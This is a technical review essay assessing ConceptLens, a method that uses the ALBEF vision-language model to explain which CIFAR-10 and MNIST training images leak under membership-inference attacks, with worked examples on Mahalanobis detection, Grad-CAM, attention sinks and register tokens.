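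The map depends on which output is used as *y*. Li and colleagues used the matching score when they located objects with Grad-CAM, so their map for a word shows where its attention makes the whole text fit the picture better. Using the probability of the hidden word "wings" would instead show where attention makes that one word more likely, and could give a different map. Chang and colleagues don't specify which output they use. It must be one of ALBEF's, because they take the maps from ALBEF's third fusion layer, and the target classifier's "airplane" score does not depend on ALBEF's attention.

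To compare groups, ConceptLens averages the maps over all the images in each group, patch by patch, and subtracts one average from the other.

### Finding unusual combinations

ConceptLens can also combine the measurements into a single verdict on each image. Its detector, an elliptic envelope, learns from normal images alone and flags any image that lies too far from them. For leakage, the normal images are the low-risk ones. Chang and colleagues measure how far an image's measurements *x* are from the normal ones with the Mahalanobis distance:

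$$D_M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

The vector μ holds the average of each measurement, and the covariance matrix Σ records how much the measurements vary and how they vary together. Dividing by Σ makes a deviation count for less if normal images often deviate in the same way. For the fit, Chang and colleagues cite a 1999 algorithm by Rousseeuw and Van Driessen. It estimates μ and Σ from the most tightly grouped images so that a few odd ones don't distort the estimates.

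An example with two measurements shows how this works. Suppose the normal airplane pictures have an average similarity of 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and an average posterior for "wings" of 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The two tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. The covariance matrix is then:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.0016 & 0.0032 \\ 0.0032 & 0.0100 \end{pmatrix}$$

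If the measurements follow a Gaussian distribution, 99% of normal pictures lie within a distance of 3.03. With that as the threshold, the detector treats three hypothetical pictures as follows:

| Picture | Similarity | Posterior for "wings" | Distance | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nose-on airplane on the runway | 0.34 | 0.45 | 1.6 | No |
| Fuselage in the sky, wings cropped out | 0.46 | 0.45 | 4.7 | Yes |
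| Textbook airliner | 0.54 | 0.95 | 3.7 | Yes |

The first two pictures have the same posterior for "wings", but the detector flags only one of them. The nose-on airplane is low on both measurements, as many normal pictures are, and about 29% of normal pictures would be further from the centre. The cropped fuselage matches the sentence better than average but has a low score for "wings". Only about one normal picture in 77,000 would be as far from the centre.

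The elliptic envelope also flags the textbook airliner, because that image fits the text unusually well. It flags unusually good fits as well as unusually bad ones, so a flag doesn't mean that a concept is missing. An auditor has to check the separate measurements to find out why an image was flagged.

The elliptic envelope may also fail when there are many measurements per image. According to the documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used software library that includes the method, the number of images should exceed the square of the number of measurements. Chang and colleagues' 200 low-risk images would therefore allow for 14 measurements. A single attention map over 256 patches has 256 measurements and would need more than 65,000 images. With only 200 images, the ordinary covariance matrix for 256 measurements has no inverse, so the distance formula can't be used without modification.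 Chang and colleagues do not report how many measurements enter their detector, or how they reduce the maps, if they do.

(Their definition of a false positive, read literally, describes a faulty image that the detector takes for a normal one. They must mean the usual reverse, because they report false-positive rates of 1% alongside detection rates of 100%, when the detector misses no faulty images at all.)

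### Choosing the layer, the proxy and the text

Chang and colleagues took their maps from the third fusion layer because, in sample pictures, those maps looked closest to what a person would mark. Li and colleagues had found the same layer best for locating objects. In their test, the model had to pick which of the objects detected in a photograph matched a phrase such as "green shirt". On the validation set, it picked the right object 58.5% of the time using maps from the third fusion layer, compared with 51.6% using maps from the image encoder.

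The maps only loosely resemble human attention. Li and colleagues compared them with records of people who had to answer a question about a blurred picture and could sharpen one region at a time. Over 1,374 question-picture pairs, the rank correlation between where people looked and where the maps were bright was 0.205, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Li and colleagues call this high. The test used a version of ALBEF further trained to answer questions, and the pictures were ordinary photographs much larger than CIFAR-10's.

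The third layer does less well as a detector. Chang and colleagues tested each layer on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. They used six kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, two of them at three strengths each, for a total of ten tests. Averaged over these tests, layers 1 and 2 each detected 92.6% of the altered images, and layer 3 detected 89.8%, ranking fifth of six. The gap was widest for DeepFool, an attack that makes very small changes, where layer 2 detected 64% and layer 3 detected 52.5%. Chang and colleagues consider the differences minor and kept layer 3 so that the detector would match the pictures they show.

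Their choice makes sense if a person has to read the map. But a layer whose maps look right to a person may not be the one that separates unusual images from normal ones, and neither test shows which regions the target classifier relied on.

The choice of proxy made a bigger difference. Chang and colleagues replaced ALBEF with BLIP, a later image-text model, and took the maps from BLIP's sixth layer. Detection rose from 0.66 to 0.995 for the C&W attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools a classifier, and from 0.525 to 0.995 for DeepFool. Whether one of these images counts as conceptually unusual can therefore depend on the proxy. Chang and colleagues kept ALBEF for their main experiments and note that BLIP needs more computation. They don't report testing BLIP on leaking images, so it is unclear whether "wings" would stand out as much with BLIP, or whether some other word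 would.

For airplanes, Chang and colleagues compared the plain sentence "This is an image of an airplane" with longer ones that added the sky, or the sky, wings and body. The plain sentence did slightly better, with average detection of 0.957 over the ten tests, against 0.948 and 0.947 for the longer ones. Chang and colleagues conclude that detailed concepts are more useful for explaining how a model depends on particular features than for detection, and they used plain sentences to detect high-risk images as well. A successful detection therefore isn't evidence that "wings" explains the leak, because the detector's text didn't include "wings".

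All three comparisons used adversarial images, paired with text that names the class the attack produced. An altered airplane might come with the sentence "this is an image of a bird", and ALBEF was trained to detect such mismatches between picture and text. Leaking images usually have the right label, except for mislabelled training images such as the truck labelled "airplane". This difference probably matters, because the best layer or proxy for detecting a mismatch may not be the best for finding an airplane that is correctly labelled but odd.

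### Learning concepts from the training data

An alternative is to let the training images supply the concepts. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *DNN-GP*, whose authors overlap with those of ConceptLens, built a tool that does this for adversarial and otherwise distorted images. It trains an encoder on the whole training set. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the encoder produces an 8-by-8 grid of vectors, then replaces each one with the nearest of 512 vectors in a shared codebook:

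$$z_{ij} = \arg\min_m \lVert e_{ij} - c_m \rVert$$

Here *e_ij* is the encoder's vector at one position in the grid, *c_m* is entry *m* in the codebook, and *z_ij* is the number of the chosen entry. A decoder rebuilds the picture from the chosen entries, and training adjusts the encoder, decoder and codebook together to make the copy more accurate. Each entry comes to represent a cluster of similar features that recur in the data. Wang and colleagues treat the entries as concepts.

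The tool records which entry it chose at each position and its distance from the original vector. The distance is large when a patch resembles nothing common in the training set. Wang and colleagues combine these records with summary statistics, compress the result, and pass it to another kind of outlier detector that also learns only from normal images.

These concepts have no names at first. Wang and colleagues interpreted them by looking at the images the decoder produces, and found, for instance, that entry 498 produces a black background. A codebook could have an entry for the patch of orange in the corner of the truck photograph, which nobody would think to describe in a sentence for ConceptLens. But someone must still work out what each entry means, and many entries may not correspond to anything a person would call a concept.

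On the C&W attack, DNN-GP detected every altered image at a false-positive rate of 4%, while ConceptLens with ALBEF detected 66% at 1.5%. The different false-positive rates may explain some of that gap. ConceptLens needs no training on a new dataset, whereas DNN-GP has to learn a codebook for each one from the full training set.

DNN-GP does not use the internals of the target classifier either. *CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) describes a tool that does, but the tool predicts which inputs a classifier will get wrong, not which images will leak. It uses an image-text model to list the concepts in a picture and estimates how strongly each concept is associated with the classifier's mistakes. It then combines this with the classifier's output probabilities, internal activations and uncertainty, so its assessment of a picture can change when the classifier does.

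## What ConceptLens found in the images that leak

Chang and colleagues looked for leaking images in CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Their target model was a Wide ResNet, a common type of image classifier. They trained 64 shadow models and ranked each training image by the KL divergence between its scores from models that trained on it and its scores from models that did not. They labeled the 200 images with the largest divergence high-risk and the 200 with the smallest low-risk.

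The ranking is more reliable at the top than at the bottom. If the 64 shadow models split evenly, each image has 32 of each kind. In the two-ship example, chance would then typically move the measured difference between the two mean scores by about 0.4. That is small compared with the overhead ship's true difference of 5.0, but larger than the side-view ship's 0.3. Thousands of CIFAR-10 images are probably about as safe as the side-view ship, so chance largely determines which 200 of them rank lowest. The low-risk group is best treated as a sample of the many images that hardly leak.

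### The differences between the groups

Chang and colleagues fitted their detector, the elliptic envelope, to low-risk CIFAR-10 images, using the sentence "this is an image of" followed by the class name. The detector flagged 100% of the high-risk images, with a false-positive rate of 1%. A detector fitted to low-risk MNIST digits had the same two rates.

On CIFAR-10, the high-risk images were less similar to their sentences than the low-risk ones were. ALBEF's attention to the main concept was also weaker and more spread out in the high-risk images. In the low-risk images, the Grad-CAM maps were brightest near the centre. Chang and colleagues suggest that the subject of a low-risk image is usually in the middle, though weak attention can have other causes.

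Chang and colleagues also compared the posteriors of single words for the airplane class. "Airplane" was harder for ALBEF to predict in the high-risk images than in the low-risk ones, and the difference was larger for "wings". They show these differences as distributions on a logarithmic scale and do not give numerical values.

MNIST also had a gap in similarity and a difference in where attention fell. However, the caption of the MNIST attention maps names CIFAR-10, so it is unclear which dataset they show. Chang and colleagues report no word-by-word comparison for MNIST.

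### Why an unusual image would leak

Chang and colleagues attribute these results to how a network learns a class. The network picks up features that most images of the class share, and these are enough to recognise a typical image. An image unlike the rest of its class has too few of these features, so the network memorises that image's particular content instead. The researchers suspect that the underlying cause is an imbalance in the training data.

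The first part of this account resembles Feldman's theory that a classifier has to memorise pictures that are the only ones of their kind. It also fits well with an experiment in which Carlini and colleagues added atypical examples to CIFAR-10 and found that ordinary pictures with random labels leaked most. ConceptLens might detect such pictures because its sentence includes the label.

An image that is unlike its class leaks only if training on it also makes the model fit it much better. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and plotted the losses of four images to separate how badly models fit an image they have not trained on from how well they fit it when they have. If training raises the probability of the right class from 20% to 97%, the image is easy to identify as a member of the training set. If the probability rises only to 25%, the image leaks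 little, even though it is just as unusual. ALBEF's similarity score could be equally low for both images. This is probably a small problem on CIFAR-10, where networks usually learn to label every training image correctly, but it could matter more on datasets that are harder to fit.

The suspected imbalance is harder to assess. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so any imbalance must lie within the classes. For example, the airplane class might contain many airplanes with visible wings and few without. ConceptLens could score all 5,000 airplanes in the training set to find out, but Chang and colleagues report results only for the two extreme groups.

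It is hard to tell how much a concept explains without comparing the high-risk images with the rest of their class. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 airplane images show no wings, and that the high-risk group contains 20 airplane images, 12 of them without wings. Then 1.2% of the wingless airplanes are in the high-risk group, compared with 0.2% of the others. A wingless airplane would be six times as likely to be in the group, but 988 wingless airplanes would still be outside it, so something else would have to explain why the other 12 leak so much.

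### How well the detector would work on a whole dataset

Chang and colleagues did not fit the detector to the high-risk images, so it did not simply learn to recognise them. The false-positive rate is less certain, because they do not state how many low-risk images they held back for testing. If they tested the detector on the images they had fitted it to, the 1% may mostly reflect a setting, since in scikit-learn's version of the elliptic envelope the user chooses in advance what share of those images to leave outside the envelope. If all 200 low-risk images were new to the detector, 1% would be two false positives, which is compatible with a true rate of about 0.1% to 3.6%.

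Small differences in this rate matter because high-risk images are scarce. They make up 200 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, or 0.4%. If the detector flagged all 200 but also wrongly flagged 1% of the other 49,800, it would produce 498 false alarms, and only 29% of the flagged images would be high-risk.

The rate could also be well above 1%, because most of those 49,800 images lie somewhere between the two extremes. As a rough calculation, suppose that leakage risk and a detector's score both follow bell curves over the whole training set, with a correlation of 0.7. If an auditor sets the threshold so that the detector flags only 1% of the 200 safest images, the detector catches more than 99.9% of the 200 riskiest, but it also flags about 64% of the whole training set.

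This table shows the results for different rates, if the detector catches all 200 high-risk images each time:

| False-positive rate on the other 49,800 images | False alarms | Share of flagged images in the high-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 80% |
| 1% | 498 | 29% |
| 3.6% | 1,793 | 10% |
| 64% | about 32,000 | 0.6% |

The last row is probably far too pessimistic for CIFAR-10. Real leakage does not follow a bell curve, because so many images hardly leak, and the 1% figure may well hold for those. The uncertainty is mostly about the images in between, which Chang and colleagues did not test.

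Some of the false alarms would also be images that leak. Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, count an image as vulnerable if an attack identifies it as a training image while wrongly flagging only one in a thousand non-members. In their standard CIFAR-10 setup, LiRA identified 2,435 of 25,000 training images, or almost 10%. If a tenth of all 50,000 images are vulnerable in this sense, Chang and colleagues' high-risk group contains only 4% of them. If the detector flagged that whole group and a random 1% of the other images, about 35% of the flagged images would be vulnerable, but the detector would miss 95% of the vulnerable images. It would do better if it tended to flag the riskier images among the rest, as it may well do.

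### Simpler detectors

Chang and colleagues compared ConceptLens with simpler detectors on other tasks, but not on leakage. In one task, the detectors had to find dog pictures that an attacker had altered so that an image generator would learn to draw cats. A single similarity score between picture and caption caught 89% of them, with a false-positive rate of 19%. ConceptLens caught all of them, with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. The extra measurements helped there, but they may not be needed to separate the most exposed images from the safest ones, which already differ in similarity.

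It is also unclear whether the detector needs text. Carlini and colleagues re-implemented an older attack that finds unusual images without any text, by comparing the network's features for every pair of images and selecting the 10% furthest from their nearest neighbour. An auditor could do the same with ALBEF's image features. If that separated the two groups just as well, the detection result would show that leaking images look unusual, but it would not support an explanation in terms of concepts. The MNIST result gives some reason to suspect this, since a badly written 7 has an unusual shape but no obvious counterpart to missing wings.

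Pollock and colleagues tested a simple detector on a whole training set. They recorded each image's loss after every pass through the training data, then calculated the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of these values. The loss for a typical airliner might fall close to zero within a few passes, leaving most of its values nearly the same, while the loss for the nose-on airplane might take half the training to come down, giving it a much wider range.

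Of the 250 CIFAR-10 images with the widest range, 230 (92%) were vulnerable to LiRA, whereas a random selection of 250 would have contained about 24. Ranking images by their final loss, or by how strongly small changes to the network or the image affect the result, worked much less well.

These figures are not directly comparable with Chang and colleagues' results, because Pollock and colleagues were looking for a much larger group of vulnerable images. But their test is closer to an auditor's real task of picking a few hundred images out of many thousands. The disadvantage of a loss trace is that it doesn't show why an image was hard to learn.

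### From a low score for "wings" to a claim about memory

When Chang and colleagues first discuss "wings", they say only that it "might be a reinforcing factor in the model's memory". In their summary, they say more confidently that ConceptLens identifies the concepts that influence how a model retains high-risk images.

They do not explain what a reinforcing factor is. One plausible reading is that the network recognises ordinary airplanes partly by their wings, and has to memorise the ones on which it can't find any. The term is unlikely to mean that the network stored the wings of these airplanes, because "wings" scored lower in the images that leaked. The first reading could be true, but confirming it would take much more evidence than a difference in ALBEF's scores.

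The difference would first have to be robust. Chang and colleagues do not say how many airplane images they compared, but if the classes were equally common in each group of 200, each group would have only 20 airplanes. A few mislabelled pictures could then have a large effect. Suppose ALBEF gives "wings" a posterior of 0.60 in every real airplane and 0.05 in three trucks mislabelled as airplanes. If the high-risk group's 20 images included those trucks, its average would be 0.52, even though its real airplanes scored the same as those in the low-risk group. If the scores were averaged on a logarithmic scale, the result would correspond to 0.41.

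The logarithmic scale also affects the comparison between words. If the posterior for "airplane" fell from 0.90 to 0.60 and the posterior for "wings" fell from 0.10 to 0.05, the shift for "wings" would look larger because its posterior halved. But "wings" would have dropped only 5 percentage points, against 30 for "airplane". Without the underlying numbers, it is unclear whether "wings" changed more in probability.

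A low score would also have to mean that the wings are missing or hard to see. That is likely for some of the pictures, such as the nose-on airplane or a photograph with the wings cropped out. In others, the wings may be visible but ALBEF may not recognise them. A wing seen edge-on in a CIFAR-10 image might be one pixel thick. ALBEF was trained on much larger web images and may miss it, while a classifier trained on thousands of images this small might recognise it.

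The sentence can also affect the result, because the picture has less influence on a word that is easy to predict from the rest of the text. If the longer example sentence makes "airplane" easier to predict than "wings", then "wings" would tend to shift more than "airplane" in any set of unusual airplane pictures, including ones that don't leak.

Even if the wings are missing, this would explain the leak only if the Wide ResNet relies on wings to recognise ordinary airplanes. The posteriors do not show that it does, because they come from ALBEF. Chang and colleagues made a similar inference in another experiment, where they altered airplane images so that a different network classified them as birds. The posteriors for "body" and "sky" shifted more than the one for "airplane", so they concluded that this network depended heavily on the body and the sky. The two networks may rely on different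 concepts, or "wings" may matter only for memorisation. But Chang and colleagues did not test either network by hiding these parts of the images and measuring how its answers changed.

Finally, the missing wings would have to cause these images to leak, not just tend to occur alongside the cause. The nose-on airplane has no visible wings, but it also has an unusual outline, a tight crop and tarmac where most airplane pictures have sky. Any of these could make it hard to recognise without training on it. Comparing high-risk and low-risk airplanes that match the plain sentence equally well would help narrow this down. If "wings" still scored lower in the high-risk group, a general mismatch with the class could not explain the difference.

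In their conclusion, Chang and colleagues acknowledge that finding the concepts a model depends on too heavily may not reveal the root cause of a failure, and they leave causal analysis to future work. On the evidence so far, "wings" is a reasonable hypothesis about why some airplane images leak, but the scores don't measure how likely it is to be right.

### Using ConceptLens before training

ConceptLens's main practical advantage is that it can run before anyone has trained the classifier. Once an auditor has fitted the detector, scoring a new image requires only ALBEF, the image and its label. Pollock and colleagues' method can run only once training is under way, and LiRA needs many extra models. Chang and colleagues therefore recommend ConceptLens for filtering out risky images before training.

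Fitting the detector still depends on LiRA, because Chang and colleagues used it to choose the low-risk images. An auditor who has already run LiRA on a dataset knows which of its images are exposed and does not need ConceptLens to find them. The time saved on CIFAR-10 would be modest anyway. Carlini and colleagues could train one of these classifiers in about six minutes, so 64 of them would take less than seven hours.

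ConceptLens would save much more if a detector fitted on one dataset also worked on another, or on new images from the same source. Chang and colleagues fitted separate detectors for CIFAR-10 and MNIST and report no test of either. An auditor might also be able to fit the detector to a random sample of training images, since most images leak little and the fitting method tolerates a few outliers. The auditor would then need LiRA only to check the results.

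Scoring images before training also has a limit that better calibration can't remove. Carlini and colleagues showed in the onion experiments that removing some images can expose others, so an auditor who filtered out the flagged images would have to check the remaining ones again after training.

The total amount of leakage also depends on how the developer trains the model, and it can be estimated with little computation. Jebreel and Sánchez found that LiRA's success is closely related to the ratio between a model's loss on test images and its loss on training images. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) describes a similar estimate. In a model that fits nearly all its training images closely, the share of test images with high losses indicates how many training images would have had high losses if the model had not trained on them.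 The share of non-members that a simple loss-based attack can rule out this way accurately estimates LiRA's true-positive rate. Both methods give one figure for the whole model, so they can show that it leaks but not which images are responsible.

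## Why attention to key concepts is hard to capture in the images that leak most

ConceptLens is hardest to interpret on the images an auditor most wants to explain. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that ALBEF's attention is weaker in high-risk images than in low-risk ones, and that this makes it harder for ConceptLens to capture attention on the key concepts.

Some of this difficulty is probably unavoidable. If the nose-on airplane is cropped so tightly that a classifier has to memorise the picture, ALBEF may not find the airplane's parts either. ALBEF is therefore more likely to miss visible wings in odd images.

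These errors don't cancel out when an auditor compares groups, because they are more common in one group. Suppose wings are visible in 80% of the airplane images in both the low-risk and high-risk groups. If ALBEF detects visible wings 90% of the time in the low-risk images but only 60% of the time in the high-risk ones, the measured rates are 72% and 48%, and the 24-point difference comes entirely from ALBEF's errors.

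An auditor could check for this by asking people to mark the visible wings without telling them which images leak, then comparing ALBEF's scores and maps only for pictures in which people saw wings. If attention to "wings" is still weaker in the high-risk pictures, ALBEF is failing to detect wings that are there. If the gap disappears, the high-risk pictures lack visible wings more often. Chang and colleagues' groups contain perhaps 20 airplanes each, so the auditor would need to add more from further down the risk ranking.

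Weak attention matters less for detection, because the elliptic envelope also flags images that ALBEF can't interpret. The 100% detection rate is therefore not evidence that ALBEF interprets the high-risk images correctly.

Scattered attention is also easy to over-interpret, and Chang and colleagues explained it differently across experiments. They suggested that attention scatters in the leaking images because the main subjects are in varied positions. When an image generator failed to add a national symbol to a meme, attention for the country's name did not concentrate anywhere, and they took this as a sign that ConceptLens rarely flags harmless images. When they altered an airplane picture until a classifier labelled it a bird, ALBEF's attention for "body" was scattered, and they suggested that the model might have detected one large bird and two smaller ones. Any of these explanations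 could be right, but a scattered map looks much the same in each case.

### Averaging can hide sharp attention

Because a word's cross-attention weights always add up to 1, the word cannot simply have less attention to give in high-risk images. Its attention must be spread over more patches, or fall on different ones. (The total over the patches could fall if the words also attend to the picture's summary vector and the maps leave that share out.)

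Attention can also look weak in an average map even when it is sharp in every image. Chang and colleagues' maps for high-risk and low-risk images are probably averages because they represent whole groups, though the caption doesn't mention averaging.

To separate sharp attention from diffuse attention, an auditor can calculate how many patches a word effectively uses in each image:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_j A_j \log A_j\right)$$

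Here *A_j* is the word's weight on patch *j*. If all the attention is on one patch, the result is 1. If the word attends equally to all 256 patches, the result is 256. The table compares three hypothetical groups of 200 images:

| Attention in each image | Highest value in the average map | Patches used per image |
|---|---|---|
| All on one patch, the same in every image | 1 | 1 |
| All on one patch, a different one in every image | 0.005 | 1 |
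| Equal on all 256 patches | 0.004 | 256 |

The last two groups have almost the same average map, although attention is as sharp as possible in one and completely diffuse in the other.

Real subjects cover more than one patch, but the effect is still large. Suppose ALBEF correctly locates the wings in every image and spreads its attention evenly over a 4-by-4 block of patches. If the block is always in the same place, the average map peaks at 0.0625. If the block is equally likely to be anywhere on the grid, no patch in the average map exceeds about 0.006.

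If Chang and colleagues are right that subjects are less often central in the high-risk images, the average map for that group could well look weak even if ALBEF had located every subject.

Calculating the effective number of patches for each image before comparing the groups would answer this question. Centring each map on its brightest patch before averaging would be a worse test, because even random noise would then produce a central peak.

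Averaging over classes may cause another problem. The main concept is the class name, so a map for the whole group combines attention for "airplane", "frog" and eight other words. In their work on memes, Chang and colleagues note that Grad-CAM intensity is a relative measure, so they could use it to compare memes about the same country but not memes about different countries. Intensities for "airplane" and "frog" may not be comparable either. If the high-risk group has more frogs than the low-risk group, the average maps could differ for that reason alone, so an auditor should compare the groups within each class.

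### Small subjects in small pictures

At ALBEF's pre-training size of 256 by 256 pixels, each patch covers only 2 by 2 pixels of a CIFAR-10 original. Chang and colleagues don't state the size they use, but they take the pre-trained model without further training, so this one is likely. (At the 384 by 384 pixels that Li and colleagues used when they trained ALBEF further for particular tasks, each patch would cover less than two original pixels.)

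The patch grid is already very fine compared with the detail in an enlarged CIFAR-10 image, so a finer grid would not help. Each patch contains only four original pixels' worth of colour, whereas a patch in an ordinary photograph of the same size contains 256 pixels of detail, which may be enough to show a recognisable piece of a wing. To recognise a wing in the CIFAR-10 image, ALBEF has to combine many patches that mean little separately.

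All CIFAR-10 images are the same size, though, so low resolution alone cannot explain why attention is weaker in the high-risk ones. It could be part of the explanation if their subjects are smaller or take finer detail to recognise.

In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) looked at training images that an attack could still identify in a CIFAR-10 classifier with 91.8% test accuracy. One is a tiny bird in a blue sky. If the bird is four pixels across, it covers about four of ALBEF's 256 patches. Another is a frog with a big face, so small subjects can't account for every image that leaks. They also chose the images with a simple attack that uses only the classifier's loss, and LiRA might have picked different ones.

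Chang and colleagues' tests on altered images give mixed evidence about resolution. Against the C&W attack, ConceptLens detected 66% of altered images from CIFAR-10 and 99% from CelebA, whose face photographs are much more detailed. But it also detected 99% from MNIST, whose images are even smaller than CIFAR-10's. Size may have mattered less there because digits are much simpler than airplanes.

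To test directly whether low resolution explains the gap between high-risk and low-risk images, an auditor could take large photographs of typical and unusual airplanes, shrink each one to 32 by 32 pixels, enlarge it again, and compare ALBEF's attention before and after. If attention becomes more diffuse by the same amount in both sets, low resolution does not explain the gap. If it becomes much more diffuse in the unusual airplanes, low resolution is probably part of the reason.

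### Objects that the text leaves out

Another example from Khalil and colleagues is a picture of a cat behind a red net. The leaking classifier's own heat map marked the net. ConceptLens would probably examine the picture with the sentence "this is an image of a cat", which has no word for the net.

The net might partly hide the cat, causing ALBEF to give "cat" a low probability and scatter its attention. An auditor would then see weak attention to the main concept, as with the nose-on airplane. The airplane picture is unusual for lacking something its class normally has, while the cat picture contains something extra. Even if ALBEF's attention for "cat" fell on the net, the auditor couldn't tell from the map what was there.

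The obvious remedy is to add "net" to the text, but someone has to think of the word first. ALBEF could help, because the slowly updated copy of the model that Li and colleagues used in training could predict words for things the captions had left out, such as a young woman or a beautiful waterfall. An auditor could write "an image of a cat behind a" with the next word hidden and check which words ALBEF gives the highest probability.

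The sentence itself makes some words likely, so the auditor should compare each word's probability for this picture with its probability for other cat pictures. Suppose ALBEF gives "fence" a probability of 0.20 for this picture and 0.25 for a typical cat picture, while it gives "net" 0.08 and 0.002. "Fence" is the more likely word here, but "net" better indicates how this picture differs from the others because it is 40 times as likely as usual.

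The auditor could then compare the maps for "net" and "cat". If attention is scattered for "cat" but concentrated for "net", ALBEF was able to interpret the picture, and the problem was that the word list lacked "net". If no word produces a concentrated map, the list may still be incomplete, or ALBEF may be unable to interpret the picture.

This works only for things that ALBEF learned to name, and incomplete web captions may have given it few examples of named background objects. It may also not recognise a few red lines as a net in a 32-by-32 image.

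### Patches that attract attention whatever the word

ALBEF's attention may miss the wings even in a clear picture with the right text, because a word's attention has to fall on some patches even if none are useful.

In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied attention in models that answer questions about pictures, such as LLaVA-1.5. Attention for "bird" concentrated on the bird, but some unrelated patches also got large weights. Within a given picture, these patches were the same for every word. In one example, they got large weights for both "knife" and "cup". Kang and colleagues call these patches visual attention sinks. Removing them did not significantly change the quality of the model's answers.

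A few entries in the sinks' vectors have extremely large values. The same entries are extreme for the marker at the start of a text, which attracts attention in language models although it means very little. Kang and colleagues could therefore use those entries to separate sinks from relevant patches.

The result may not carry over exactly to ALBEF, because a word in LLaVA divides its attention between the picture and the preceding text, while a word in ALBEF's cross-attention attends only to the picture. But an auditor can look for sinks in ALBEF by comparing its maps for different words. For example, "wings" might give a weight of 0.30 to a patch in the corner and 0.05 to a patch on the wing. If "image" gives the same patches 0.31 and 0.01, the corner's high weight has nothing to do with wings. Subtracting the "image" map from the "wings" map leaves −0.01 in the corner and 0.04 on the wing.

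### Where the image encoder stores information

Some of these patches may be unusual before any word attends to them. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2% of the patch vectors in DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained without labels or captions, were roughly ten times as long as the rest. ALBEF's image encoder is also a vision transformer, and 2% of a grid like ALBEF's would be about five or six patches. The long vectors in DINOv2 appeared mostly in plain background areas, where each patch closely resembles its neighbours.

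Darcet and colleagues tested what these long vectors contain by training simple linear models on them. The models predicted a patch's exact position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary patch vector, but only 22.8% of the time from a long one. The long vectors were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels, but much better for classifying the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft, a model using a single long vector was right 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for a model using a single ordinary one.

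Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses patches with little information of their own to store information about the whole image. If ALBEF does the same, a patch of empty sky could hold information about the airplane, including its wings. Attention from "wings" to that patch would then help ALBEF process the image, but it would confuse an auditor.

These findings bear on the wider dispute about whether attention explains anything. The sinks that Kang and colleagues removed had large weights but hardly affected the answers, which supports Espinosa Zarlenga's doubts about the faithfulness of attention. A map that is bright on one of the patches that Darcet and colleagues found may correctly record where the network got its information, but that information isn't necessarily about that part of the picture. An auditor has to rule out both problems before concluding that a map shows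 where the wings are.

To fix this, Darcet and colleagues retrained the networks with a few extra vectors, called registers, that belong to no part of the picture. The networks then stored the information in the registers, and the long patch vectors disappeared. DINOv2 became slightly more accurate at classifying ImageNet pictures, and a method that finds objects from its features improved from 35.3 to 55.4 on a standard test. But cleaner maps don't necessarily locate objects better. With OpenCLIP, which learns from pictures and captions as ALBEF does, the score on the same test fell from 38.8 to 37.1.

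### Does ALBEF have this problem?

Darcet and colleagues did not test ALBEF, whose image encoder is fairly small, with 86 million parameters. In DINOv2, only the three largest of six model sizes had the long vectors. But the team also saw unusual bright spots in an OpenCLIP model the same size as ALBEF's encoder.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the experiments on more networks and found that small networks can have many long vectors too. A base-sized OpenCLIP model had at least as many as a much larger one. Its long vectors also seemed to hold information about the whole picture, since a classifier trained on them was right 69% of the time, compared with 59% for ordinary ones. Two other kinds of network, which process the image at several scales, behaved differently. In one of them, the long vectors were worse than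 ordinary ones for classifying the picture.

They also found that bright spots in an attention map don't always have long vectors. In one version of DINOv2, a patch dominated the attention map even though its vector was of ordinary length. An auditor who checked only the lengths of ALBEF's patch vectors could therefore miss a distorted map. Baxevanakis and colleagues consider the origin of the long vectors an open question.

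*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how these long vectors form. In an OpenCLIP image encoder of the same design as ALBEF's, fewer than ten neurons in the sixth layer were consistently very active at the affected patches. The researchers copied these neurons' highest activation to patches they chose and set it to zero elsewhere. This let them move the long vectors around the image, and even arrange them in the shape of a heart.

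They then moved them out of the image, into one extra vector added without any new training. OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%, whereas it fell by about 20% when they silenced the neurons instead. The network evidently has to store this information somewhere, but not necessarily where the bright spot was.

This suggests a test for ConceptLens. An auditor could look for similar neurons in ALBEF's image encoder, move their activity into an extra vector, and recalculate the maps for both risk groups. If attention becomes equally sharp in both groups, the artefacts caused the gap. If it stays weaker in the high-risk images, the auditor should look at the other causes. The test takes no retraining. But ALBEF's fusion encoder was trained without an extra vector, so the auditor should first check that ALBEF's matching scores stay about the same.

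It is hard to guess which group would have more artefacts. They tend to appear in plain areas such as blue sky, which can fill much of an image that leaks, like one of a tiny bird, or an image that hardly leaks at all, like one of an ordinary airliner.

### What Grad-CAM can and cannot correct

Grad-CAM should remove some of these distortions, because it darkens patches whose attention weights have little effect on the output.

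However, the gradient can make whole maps brighter or dimmer for reasons unrelated to the picture. Suppose the output is a probability *p*, which the model calculates from a score *z* by the usual conversion for two options. Then:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial A_j} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial A_j}$$

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is 50% and shrinks towards zero as *p* approaches 0% or 100%. The same factor applies to the probability of a hidden word, as long as the scores of the other words don't change.

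If "wings" has a posterior of 0.60 in a typical airplane and 0.05 in an odd one, the factor is 0.24 for the typical airplane and 0.0475 for the odd one. The odd airplane's map would be about a fifth as bright, even if both scores responded to attention in the same way. Its dimness would only reflect the low posterior and would add no separate evidence about the concept.

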